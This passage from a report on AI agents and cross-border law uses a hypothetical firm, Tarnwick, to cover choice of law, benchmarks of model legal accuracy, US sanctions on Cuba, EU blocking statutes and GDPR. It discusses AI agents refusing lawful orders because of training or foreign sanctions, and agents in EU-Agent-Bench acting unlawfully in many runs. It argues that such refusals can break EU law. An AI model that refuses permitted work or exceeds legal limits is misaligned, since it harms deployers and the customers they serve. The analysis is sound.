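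Data can cause harm in many places at once. *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) compares EU and Japanese law on cross-border data transfers, finds that the place of the harmful event does not work as a connecting factor for them, and considers using the law of the parties' contract instead. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024) recounts expert evidence to the European Parliament about EU case law that lets the victim of an internet harm claim part of the compensation in every country where part of the harm occurs. The expert thought this untenable for disputes in virtual worlds and preferred to rely on the place where the victim's life is centred.

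If a developer defined "illegal" by the law of the server's or the user's location, a deployer could change what its agent was willing to do by changing a setting. The deployer's real seat and the place of harm are much better tests, although an agent has to predict the place of harm before it acts, while a court sees it afterwards. Svantesson instead suggests "market sovereignty", under which a state may regulate online conduct if it can effectively shut that conduct out of its market. That would give France a claim over the misquoted price because Tarnwick sells there, wherever its agent runs. Svantesson adds that such a test needs safeguards, including a way to balance the interests of other states. Several countries could claim the same seller, so the test helps an agent find laws that apply but not choose between them.

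### What UNCITRAL and the Hague Conference have settled

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, as Kern explains, a contract remains valid even if no human reviewed what the software did, and two automated systems can make a contract with each other. The parties can also write their contract in computer code.

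The Model Law also covers who is responsible for a machine's actions. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. Otherwise, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the output was unexpected. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. In a country that had enacted these rules, the €3,800 quote would be attributed to Tarnwick, but a quote of €38 probably could not be held against it.

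National laws currently differ considerably. According to Kern, the prevailing view in Germany treats an AI system as its user's tool, so its declarations bind the user. The United Arab Emirates has given such technology its own legal capacity but holds the business owner liable for what it does. Some countries, including Argentina and Vietnam, have made a reservation to the CISG that keeps a written-form requirement. Kern concludes that an AI system cannot make a binding declaration in a sale involving a party from one of these countries.

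The Model Law offers little help in deciding whose law applies. It leaves the consequences of attribution to the applicable substantive law, so a court that has attributed the quote to Tarnwick must still find out which country's law decides what Tarnwick owes. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) lists unresolved problems. Courts may find it hard to locate the parties or, where a contract has no clause choosing a court or a law, to identify a connecting factor. It is also unclear how far traditional ideas about where parties make and perform a contract apply to automated, intangible contracts.

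The Hague Conference is not close to answering these questions. In the January 2026 report, its secretariat asked member states only for a mandate to keep monitoring AI and automated contracting and to report again in 2027. Any further work, including on new rules, would need a separate decision. The secretariat gives priority to central bank digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens. Meanwhile, courts will have to apply the existing rules to agents. Svantesson thinks they mostly can, because AI raises new versions of problems that the internet had already raised.

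### Do models notice which country is at issue?

A model can look for the applicable law only if it notices that the answer depends on the country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models from American and Chinese developers sixty short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. They submitted each prompt in English and Chinese, under three system prompts, and recorded which country's rules the model assumed in each of the 2,520 answers.

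When the system prompt demanded a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this pattern, whichever country they came from. They assumed one country's rules less often when there was no system prompt. In that condition, the American models assumed US rules in 29.2% of their English answers, and mostly compared countries or kept to general principles in the rest. Over all three conditions, GPT-5.4 assumed US rules in a quarter of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in more than half.

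So models default to US law in English, and more strongly when they have to commit to an answer. This is a problem for agents, because an agent sending a notice of dismissal has to specify a number of days, while a chatbot can reply that employment law varies by country. However, the study's prompts were phrases without context, and an agent at Tarnwick would have addresses, contracts and company records to go on. The study also doesn't show what happens in Dutch, French or Spanish, which would test whether a model chooses the law by the language of the prompt or falls back on the biggest legal systems in its training data.

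In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside law. They graded three widely used models' answers to questions that real users had asked chatbots, on subjects from health to personal finance. A US-centred perspective was among the four most common failings, and web search did not consistently improve the answers.

### Can models choose the right law?

Posner and Saran ran the most direct test of choice of law, repeating an experiment that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had carried out with 61 US federal judges. In the case, a passenger is seriously injured in a car accident and sues the driver. Kansas law caps her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the choice between them is worth half a million dollars. The court is either in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident, or in South Dakota,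 which follows the second *Restatement*. The experimenters took the *Restatement* to favour the law of the state where both parties lived, and they never set the accident in that state. They also varied which party was more sympathetic.

The judges chose the expected law 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each did so in all 200 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Two older models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, reached 50%. GPT-4.1 followed the law every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming. It seems to have applied the law of the parties' common home whatever the local rule was, a mistake that a test in a single state could have missed.

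The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Posner and Saran doubt that every judge who departed from the expected answer was wrong, since the *Restatement* test leaves room for judgement. Many judges also seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of cases when the law required it in 46%. The task was also much simpler than Tarnwick's, because the model knew which court it was sitting in, received every relevant statute and case, and had only two laws to choose from, neither of which made it illegal to comply with the other. Still, the result is good evidence that the best models can apply the method once someone has assembled the materials.

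A model had more difficulty with European rules on which court may hear a case. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested it on sixty invented disputes under the EU's jurisdiction rules. Two graduate students in private international law had agreed on the reference answers. With a basic prompt, 40.6% of outputs met all the requirements. Adding the legal texts raised this to 53.3%, and a strict answer format to 56.1%. When software also checked each answer for consistency and allowed one repair, the figure reached 79.4%. The researchers had developed the retrieval system on the same sixty cases, so it may do less well on new ones. Expert reviewers also found an answer that passed the automatic checks but confused the courts of a country with those of one city.

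Better legal materials are becoming easier to get. In April 2026 a Swiss-based project launched the Choice of Law Dataverse, an open collection of legislation, court decisions and country reports from a hundred jurisdictions. An agent could use it to look up the conflict rules of a country that its training covered poorly, although the results of Ma and colleagues suggest that it would still make many errors with the texts alone.

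### Can models apply the law they have chosen?

Once the applicable law has been chosen, a model has to keep that country's rules apart from those of other countries. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 385 sets of facts, each with answers under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. The contract may need a guardian's approval in China and a legal representative's in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

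In the easiest task, the model answers for one named country. In the next, it picks the option that gives the right conclusions for all three countries. In the hardest, it receives a pool of conclusions and assigns the right one to each country. The table gives the percentage of questions that four leading models from mid-2026 answered correctly.

| Model | One named country | Combined answer for three countries | Each conclusion to its country |
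|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recall the right rules and still match them to the wrong country. That would be a serious fault in an agent like Tarnwick's, which has to keep track of several countries' laws at once. But the drop is suspiciously large. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a third model had all given the same answer, and it would be strange if the next versions of two of those models had lost the ability to answer more than half of these questions. The answer format may account for some of the gap. The filter also removed questions that are hard for models, which helps to explain the near-perfect scores on the easier tasks.

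Models do worse at citing legal sources. When Yang and colleagues required both a correct answer and the correct statutes to support it, the best average score was 52.1 out of 100, for Claude Opus 4.8. A compliance officer checking the agent's reasoning would often find that it cited the wrong provision, or only some of the right ones.

Accuracy can also vary with the place. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) set the same hundred everyday legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and asked three models from late 2024 to identify and summarise a relevant law. The rate at which the models misstated the law differed significantly between cities. Developers have since replaced those models, but one finding may be more durable. An answer was much less likely to be wrong if the model gave the same answer each time it was asked. An agent could therefore ask itself the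 same legal question ten times and refer the matter to a lawyer if the answers differed.

### Tests of agents at work

In all these tests the model only has to give an answer, whereas an agent takes actions. The closest test of agents is *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which places a model inside an organisation in the EU and gives it ordinary requests that it can carry out legally or illegally. The requests cover data protection, discrimination, copyright, competition, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. The researchers wrote sixty requests and expanded them to six hundred with automatic variations. They then checked the instructions that each agent sent to its software tools against a list of what EU law allows.

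The best of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed within the law in 55.3% of its runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1%. These models date from 2025, and the rates are rough because the researchers dropped every run in which the agent didn't use the necessary tool. This left only about 30% of runs in the worst-affected category. When the researchers put the text of the relevant EU law into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and told it to comply, its score hardly changed, so lack of access to the law was not the main problem, at least for this model.

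*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) takes a similar approach to US copyright law. Its agents have to finish realistic professional tasks without using restricted material, sometimes for a user who has told them copyright is a low priority.

Both benchmarks fix the legal system in advance, so neither tests whether an agent can work out during a task whose law applies. A test of that would look more like Task A, where the agent would get an order from Havana, a chart of who owns Tarnwick and access to the invoicing system, with no hint that American or European law might be a problem. The researchers would see whether it checked which laws applied before it sent the invoice.

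## Sanctions, and laws that forbid obeying them

Sanctions are trade restrictions that a government imposes for foreign policy reasons. The strictest kind, blocking, requires everyone it covers to freeze a target's property and stop dealing with the target. Task A falls under the US embargo on Cuba, the longest-running US sanctions programme according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Trump Administration Begins to Implement New Cuba Secondary Sanctions Regime* (2026). The United States has tightened the embargo repeatedly since May 2026.

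### How US sanctions reach foreign firms

US sanctions mainly apply to "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company and, under most programmes, not a US person. The main exceptions are Iran and Cuba. Global Sanctions attributes the Cuban exception to the embargo's legal basis, the Trading with the Enemy Act, which no other sanctions programme still uses. Most programmes are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977.

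OFAC also counts indirect ownership. In *OFAC Case No. CU 2016 334368 1*, it applied the Cuba rules to a Chinese company that a US person owned through a company in the British Virgin Islands. Tarnwick would gain nothing by putting another holding company between the American parent and the Dutch subsidiary.

When a sanctions programme doesn't cover subsidiaries, rules on facilitation limit a US parent's ability to leave a forbidden deal to one of them. The Iran regulations, for example, forbid a US person to approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's transaction that the US person could not carry out itself. Tarnwick's three companies share one agent. Under a programme with such a rule, the agent could cause a violation by following the group's usual workflow and sending a sale by the Singapore company to the parent for credit approval. Changing the workflow is also risky,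 because the Iran regulations treat it as facilitation if a US person alters its procedures so that a foreign affiliate can accept a particular deal without the approval it used to need.

IEEPA also makes it unlawful to cause someone else's violation, and this applies to foreign firms with no American owner. CSE TransTel, a Singaporean engineering company, paid OFAC about $12 million in 2017 over projects in Iran. It had paid its suppliers in dollars from an account in Singapore, so the payments went through American banks, which did not know they concerned Iran. The company had promised its bank in writing not to use the account for Iranian business.

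Dollar payments connected with Cuba have become harder to make since then. Until September 2026, American banks could process such a payment if it began and ended outside the United States and neither side was subject to US jurisdiction. OFAC withdrew this permission on 30 September, and banks may now reject such payments but not process them. Tarnwick's Dutch subsidiary never qualified because its parent is American, but a Dutch-owned competitor did. An agent relying on what its model had learned by the summer would give that competitor out-of-date advice.

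Secondary sanctions can apply to a deal that involves no American person, payment or product. The United States threatens to sanction foreign firms that do business with a target, and a sanctioned firm can lose its banks and its American customers. Executive Order 14404 of 1 May 2026 authorised secondary sanctions over dealings with Cuba for the first time, according to *Executive Order Imposing Sanctions on Those Responsible for Repression in Cuba*. The order named sectors such as energy, defence and mining, according to Greenberg Traurig's *U.S. Establishes New Cuba Sanctions Authority, Including Secondary Sanctions Risk*, and OFAC added manufacturing and three other sectors in November. The order covers firms that operate in a listed sector now or have done so in the past.

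OFAC softened the threat somewhat in November 2026, when it said that the US government generally does not target foreigners for transactions that it allows its own nationals to make. It also does not intend to target foreign firms in the marine sector for helping to supply food, medicine or medical devices, a list that does not include industrial pumps.

A Dutch-owned firm that sold Cuba pumps with no American parts, for euros, would normally break neither Dutch nor US law, so an agent that refuses only illegal tasks would complete the sale. The agent's deployer would presumably want a warning about secondary sanctions first, so the agent has to distinguish what the law prohibits from what a government may punish even though it is legal.

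The EU claims a narrower reach. Its sanctions bind EU nationals, companies incorporated in a member state and anyone doing business at least partly in the EU. Since 2024 it has also required EU companies to make their "best efforts" to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining its Russia sanctions, which puts a duty on the parent without applying EU law directly to the subsidiary. The EU has no sanctions on Cuba.

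### Who owns the customer

Checking a customer's name against a sanctions list is not enough, because sanctions also cover companies that people on the list own. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least half of it. Suppose a distributor in Panama orders pumps from Tarnwick. One blocked shareholder owns 30% of the distributor and another owns 25%. Together they hold 55%, so the distributor is blocked even though its own name is on no list.

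The rule also applies through chains of companies, sometimes with odd results. If a blocked person owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of the distributor, the distributor is blocked, although the person's economic share is only 25%. If the person owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of the distributor, the rule does not block the distributor, although the person's economic share is 49%.

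In Cuba the rule matters most for GAESA, a conglomerate run by the Cuban military. The May order's first sanctions targeted GAESA, and customers of any entity that GAESA owns 50% or more also risk secondary sanctions, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs New Executive Order Imposing US Secondary Sanctions Targeting Cuba*. The percentage makes little difference here for US persons, because the embargo already bars them from dealing with Cuban nationals generally.

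EU guidance also adds up the stakes of listed owners, so the distributor with shares of 30% and 25% fails the EU test too. The EU considers control as well as ownership. If a listed person owns 40% of a company and can appoint most of its board, the EU presumes under its guidance that the person controls the company, unless the company proves otherwise. OFAC's rule counts only ownership, although OFAC advises caution with companies that a blocked person controls. An agent could work out the American answer from a shareholder register with simple arithmetic. It would also need the articles of association, any shareholder agreement and some judgement to work out the European answer.

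### Export controls

Sanctions depend mostly on who is dealing with whom, whereas US export controls apply to the goods themselves, even outside the US. If American parts make up more than a tenth of the value of a Dutch pump, sending it to Cuba generally requires a US licence, regardless of who owns the seller. The parts list might therefore matter as much to the agent as the ownership chart. Using an intermediary to hide a pump's final destination would be evasion, which a later section covers.

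In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the affiliates rule, an ownership test modelled on OFAC's. The rule extends export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned, separately or together, by companies on the US Entity List (BIS, 2025). The government suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In return, China suspended the worldwide use of its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that the US suspension covers all countries, even though it came from a deal with China.

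BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) slightly lengthens the suspension, keeping the rule on hold through 10 January 2027. An exporter therefore does not have to apply the rule in early December 2026, but an agent arranging a delivery for late January should check again whether it applies.

Export controls have also begun to cover computing that a customer uses from abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for companies whose ultimate parent is American. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS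 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exporter must report any transaction made under the exception. The exception could benefit Tarnwick's Singapore subsidiary but not a local competitor.

### Whether the developer supplies a prohibited service

The Cuba regulations, which bind the developer as a US company, forbid dealings in property in which Cuba or a Cuban national has an interest. They define property to include contracts and services. The developer's model performs most of Task A, but the developer's customer is Tarnwick, and the developer may not know that the pumps are going to Havana.

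OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving that a firm knew what it was doing, so ignorance is not a complete defence. Microsoft paid OFAC about $3 million in 2023 over software and services that reached sanctioned customers, including some in Cuba. Microsoft had sold much of the software through resellers and often did not know who the final customers were. SAP, a German software company, paid about $2 million in 2021, partly because customers in other countries had given employees in Iran access to its American cloud services.

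In both cases, sanctioned customers or people in sanctioned countries used the software themselves. Tarnwick's buyer never uses the model and only receives an invoice it wrote. If Tarnwick had typed the invoice in a word processor, few lawyers would say the word processor's maker had exported a service to Cuba. But an American broker who negotiated the sale would clearly break the rules, and the agent does much of a broker's work.

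From 2016 to 2018, OFAC's General License H allowed foreign subsidiaries of US companies to trade with Iran. It also allowed their parents to keep providing "automated and globally integrated" business systems, such as email and accounting, if these worked passively and without human intervention. This permission suggests that OFAC thought providing such systems could otherwise be a prohibited service. An agent that negotiates prices isn't passive, so the licence might not have covered it. The licence is more relevant to a parent that shares an agent with its subsidiary than to an outside developer.

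A developer might also invoke the exemption for information, which Congress created to take books, films and similar materials out of the embargo. But the exemption excludes business consulting and any material that was unfinished when the parties made their deal. A model writes its answers on request, so this defence looks weak.

OFAC's autumn 2026 answers on Cuba deal with matters such as travel, bank payments and ports, and do not mention AI agents. Judging by the software cases, a developer that sells general access to a model and knows nothing about the Cuban sale probably runs a small risk. The risk would be much greater if the developer's monitoring flagged the order and the developer did nothing, or if the buyer in Havana held the account.

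### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A software supplier can also apply one jurisdiction's sanctions to a customer in another. In July 2025 the EU put Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on its sanctions list. Days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although Nayara said it had paid for them in full. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft was acting only on its own reading of EU sanctions and that neither US nor Indian law required it to stop. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them, before the court ruled.

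Whether Microsoft had to act depends on which of its companies supplied the service. EU sanctions would bind an Irish subsidiary in full, but an American or Indian one only for business done in the EU. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. When the United States blocked Rosneft in October 2025, that stake was just too small to block Nayara automatically under US ownership rules. The EU had listed Nayara by name, so the size of Rosneft's stake did not matter under EU law.

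Tarnwick depends on its developer in the same way. If an American developer decided to cut off every customer that traded with Cuba, the Dutch subsidiary would lose its agent even if Dutch law allowed the trade. India had no general law against obeying EU sanctions, so Microsoft probably faced nothing worse than a claim for breach of contract. In some countries, however, withdrawing service to obey foreign sanctions can itself be an offence.

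### When refusing is also illegal

A company can sometimes obey two countries' laws even when they differ sharply. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), American states accused London reinsurers of conspiring to restrict the insurance available in the United States. British law allowed the alleged agreement, but US competition law did not. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the laws did not conflict, because the reinsurers could obey both by not making such an agreement. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the Court should still have asked whether it was reasonable to apply US law to a market that Britain already regulated.

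A direct conflict in this strict sense exists only if obeying one country's law means breaking another's. If EU law merely allowed sales to Cuba, Tarnwick could comply with both EU and US law by declining the order. But the 1996 EU regulation is a blocking statute, a law that forbids people or firms to comply with specified foreign laws. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* recounts that the EU adopted it in response to the Helms-Burton Act, a US law of the same year that tightened the embargo. Article 5 forbids compliance with the listed US laws "actively or by deliberate omission", so refusing the order can break it.

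The regulation doesn't oblige anyone to trade with Cuba, though. Tarnwick may turn the order down because the buyer pays late or the factory has no pumps to spare, but not because of the US ban. Whether there is a direct conflict therefore depends on Tarnwick's reasons, which an agent usually records. If the agent logs "declined, US sanctions", that entry is evidence against Tarnwick in the Netherlands.

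A German case shows how a court would treat such evidence. Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet lines to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. When the United States reimposed sanctions on the bank in 2018, Telekom cancelled the contracts without giving a reason. Mondaq's *Top EU Court Rules on the EU Blocking Regulation Against US Sanctions* notes that Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The bank argued that Telekom was obeying US law, and a court in Hamburg asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) for guidance.

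In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2021), usually known as *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, the CJEU held that Article 5 applies even if no American authority has ordered a firm to do anything. A firm may in principle end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the firm was complying with US sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. The court was concerned that the ban would otherwise lose its effect, because the customer can rarely obtain evidence of the firm's reasons.

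A general policy might supply another reason. Vinge's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* recalls that the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, would have accepted an ethics policy that the firm applied consistently and systematically. A developer's usage policy might help a deployer if it restricted business with repressive governments everywhere, but one that named only the countries under US embargo would look like compliance with US law. A refusal that came from the model's training would raise the same problem, since Tarnwick chose the agent and could hardly blame the software for refusing.

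The CJEU also allowed national courts to annul a cancellation if this did not impose disproportionate losses on the firm. Polieri and Nazar describe the test as weighing the regulation's aims against the firm's exposure to US sanctions and the resulting economic loss. According to Poll's *One case in thirty years* (2026), the Hamburg court restored Bank Melli's contracts in October 2022, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Telekom's challenge in 2023.

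The judgment concerned existing contracts, and timing matters for Task A as well. Tarnwick may face a penalty if it refuses the Cuban order, but until it accepts the order there is no contract for a court to restore. If the agent agrees to the sale and then discovers the embargo, cancelling would put Tarnwick in much the same position as Telekom. An agent should therefore check sanctions before it accepts an order, even if it plans to check again before shipping.

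### How often Europe enforces its ban

European authorities seldom enforce the ban themselves. Poll, who campaigns against the embargo and so is not neutral, collected the German government's answers to parliament. Germany caps the fine at €500,000. Between 2009 and March 2015 it opened one case, which it later dropped, and by January 2019 it had punished nobody. Firms across the EU filed only 63 reports about the effects of the listed foreign laws between August 2018 and March 2021, 35 of them about Cuba.

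Poll infers from these figures that nobody is looking, which seems right given how many European banks avoid Cuban payments. Poll's group in Berlin had raised about €18,700 for events about the blocking statute when GoFundMe froze the campaign over Cuba-related compliance and refunded the donors.

An agent that weighed only the likely penalties would choose US sanctions over the laws that forbid obeying them nearly every time. It would be reasoning like the "AI henchman" that O'Keefe and co-authors warn against, even though the result looks cautious. Agents could also make refusals more visible. A bank clerk who turns away a Cuban customer may leave no trace, but an agent that handles every order for a large firm could leave hundreds of written refusals for a regulator or a claimant to find.

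### Which foreign laws the ban covers

The EU regulation applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, which did not include Executive Order 14404 in May 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *The 1 May 2026 Executive Order on Cuba* called it an open question whether the European Commission would add the order. Unless it does, a Dutch-owned firm that refuses a Cuban sale purely for fear of the new secondary sanctions has a good argument that it has not broken Article 5. Spain has promised its companies in Cuba political support. Its foreign minister said in September that Spain would defend them and that the Commission backed this position, as reported in 14ymedio's *España “defenderá a sus empresas” en Cuba y rechaza las sanciones* (2026).

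The case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague shows how quickly a refusal to serve a customer could change from lawful to unlawful. The United States put the court itself on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to activate the blocking statute before a temporary US licence runs out. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reports that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called activation a last resort in November. Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* (2026) reports that the EU's justice commissioner still gave no clear answer on 4 December. A Dutch software firm that dropped the court as a customer today because of the US sanctions would not break Article 5, but the same decision would become an offence if the EU added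 those sanctions to the annex.

Other countries have similar laws. Canada forbids its companies and their leadership from complying with US measures against trade with Cuba, as Freshfields explains. The United States forbids American companies and the foreign subsidiaries they control from joining boycotts it does not support, chiefly the Arab League's boycott of Israel.

China has built a broader system since 2021. In January of that year, its commerce ministry issued rules requiring Chinese firms to report foreign laws that improperly stop them from trading with third countries. The ministry can then forbid compliance with such a law, and a firm can apply for an exemption. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, bars any organisation or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, another country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations,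 and it lets the victims sue. Regulations of March 2025 allow officials to summon an offender and order it to change course.

An agent can look up the EU's annex, but the Chinese law has no equivalent list, so someone has to judge whether a foreign measure is discriminatory. If Tarnwick's agent turned away a Chinese buyer because the United States had sanctioned it, the buyer might have a claim in a Chinese court.

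### Comity, compulsion and licences

Courts and governments have several ways to ease a direct conflict between laws, but a firm cannot rely on any of them in advance. One is comity, a court's restraint out of respect for another country's laws and interests. Chinese vitamin C makers, accused of fixing prices for American buyers, argued that Chinese law had required them to do so. The US Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges should consider the Chinese government's account of its own law respectfully but need not accept it. In 2021, sixteen years after the case began, an appeals court accepted that Chinese law had required the price-fixing and dismissed the case on grounds of comity, reversing a judgment of about $147 million. An agent cannot sensibly approve a sale on the chance that a court will show such restraint years later.

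Under the foreign-compulsion defence, a firm argues that a foreign government forced it to break the law. Permission or encouragement from that government is not enough. A blocking statute gives this defence weak support, because it forbids refusing a sale for one particular reason but doesn't order anyone to sell. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), executives of a Pennsylvania company faced charges over sales of water-purifying resin to Cuba, some of them through foreign subsidiaries. They cited Canadian and European blocking laws, but the court declined to dismiss the charges. Tarnwick's parent could expect a similar ruling.

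A licence is more dependable because it removes one of the two prohibitions before anyone acts. After the American investment firm Cerberus bought the Austrian bank BAWAG, the bank closed its Cuban customers' accounts in 2007, and Austria opened proceedings under its blocking rules. BAWAG then obtained US permission to keep the customers, and Austria dropped the case.

Tarnwick would find a US licence much harder to get. Since 1992 the Cuba regulations have barred OFAC from licensing most exports to Cuba by American-owned firms in other countries, with exceptions for goods such as medicine and telecommunications equipment, but not ordinary pumps. Even applying could cause legal trouble in Europe. A 2014 copy of the annex, *Laws, Regulations and Other Legislative Instruments*, lists obtaining US licences for business with Cuba among the American rules' requirements. In its guidance, the Commission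 therefore expects an EU firm to ask it for authorisation before applying for a US licence.

The EU can also authorise a firm to obey the US ban if disobeying would seriously damage the firm's interests or the EU's. Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20* summarises the German court's view that the Commission grants this sparingly and that a mere risk of economic loss is not enough. The Commission has granted it at least once, in 2020, when it allowed Clearstream, a Frankfurt company that holds securities for investors, to follow US sanctions in a particular case. The EU's General Court later upheld the decision. Authorisation is probably Tarnwick's best option if it wants to decline the order because of the US ban. The CJEU counted it against Telekom that it had never applied for one.

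### What an agent can do instead of refusing

Refusal is still a sound default for most sanctions. A Dutch firm that turns down a sale because EU sanctions forbid it does not risk breaching a blocking statute at home. In the EU, the agent can identify the exceptions by checking whether the law behind its objection is on the short list in the annex.

If the law is on that list, the agent should stop before it accepts or declines the order, or does anything else that is hard to undo. It can truthfully tell the buyer that the order has arrived and that someone at Tarnwick needs to review it. The agent then writes up the conflict for the people who have to decide, covering the US rule and the ownership that triggers it, Article 5, any American parts in the pumps, the payment currency, and what is known about the buyer's owners. It should also include the options, such as applying to the European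 Commission for an authorisation or declining for a genuine commercial reason.

The agent should not supply that commercial reason itself. A manager who asks it for "a reason that isn't sanctions" may be asking for a false record, and under *Bank Melli* the burden is on Tarnwick to show that the reason was genuine. The agent's log should record that it found two laws in conflict and left the decision to others.

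The agent should send the question to the Dutch subsidiary's own management and Dutch lawyers, and remind them that the US ban personally binds any US citizens among them. If the agent instead asks the parent's lawyers in the United States, and they tell the subsidiary to decline because of the embargo, the subsidiary still breaks the EU regulation by following their advice. The American parent needs separate legal advice, since the Cuban sale could expose it to penalties in the United States.

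The pause cannot last long, because the EU regulation bans deliberate omissions and an order that lapses after six weeks in a review queue looks much like a refusal. Tarnwick must also inform the Commission within thirty days of learning that the US rules affect its interests, and the Netherlands penalises firms that fail to do so, according to Poll. The agent can include the deadline in its report and remind someone before it passes.

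Firms use agents partly to avoid having a person check every order, so leaving such cases to people gives up some of that benefit. An agent that stopped at every possible match with a sanctions list would overwhelm the legal department, and busy staff might start approving its reports unread. But few orders involve a law that another country forbids the firm to obey. Tarnwick might receive such an order from Cuba every few months. The next section covers conflicting legal orders about data, which may be more common.

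## Data and AI laws that apply outside the country that passed them

In Task B, Tarnwick's agent sends Dutch customer records to Singapore for credit scoring, and the scores come back to Rotterdam. EU data law still applies to the records in Singapore, and other countries' laws can apply to copies that suppliers keep along the way, with a different fact triggering each law.

| Law | What triggers it | Task B |
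|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | A business establishment in the EU, or people in the EU whom a foreign firm serves or monitors | Applies |
| CLOUD Act, US | Control of the data by a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction | Can reach copies held by American suppliers |
| Bulk data rule, US | Sensitive data about Americans, and a recipient tied to a listed country such as China | Does not apply |
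| Limits on foreign requests, China | Storage of the data in China | Applies only to copies stored there |
| AI Act, EU | A deployer in the EU, or use of an AI system's output there | Applies, but the credit-scoring rules start in December 2027 |

Singapore's data law also covers what the sister company does with the records, but the company has fewer duties if it only handles them for the Dutch subsidiary.

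### Who the GDPR covers

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and protects personal data, which means information about an identifiable living person. It covers a self-employed plumber's payment history but not data about a company as such.

The main duties fall on the controller, the person or firm that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Tarnwick's Dutch subsidiary is a controller. The Singapore company is a processor if it only runs scores on the subsidiary's instructions, but it becomes a controller if it also uses the records for its own purposes.

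Under Article 3, the GDPR covers any use of personal data in the context of a firm's establishment in the EU, even if the computer doing the work is elsewhere. This alone brings Task B under the GDPR. A firm with no EU establishment is covered if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Neither test depends on nationality, so a Brazilian farmer in Zeeland has the same protection as her Dutch neighbour.

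The EDPB, the board of EU data regulators, stresses in *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023) that the test applies to each use of data and not to a company as a whole. An agent therefore cannot classify the entire Singapore company as covered or not covered. The company's payroll for local staff may fall outside the GDPR even though its work on the Dutch records falls inside it.

### When a tool call becomes a transfer

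The GDPR has extra rules for transfers of personal data to other countries but doesn't define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) counts a disclosure as a transfer if it meets three criteria. The sender must be subject to the GDPR for the activity in question. It must send the data, or make them available, to a separate controller or processor, which can be a company in the same group. The recipient must also be outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Showing the recipient a record on a screen in another country is enough to make the data available.

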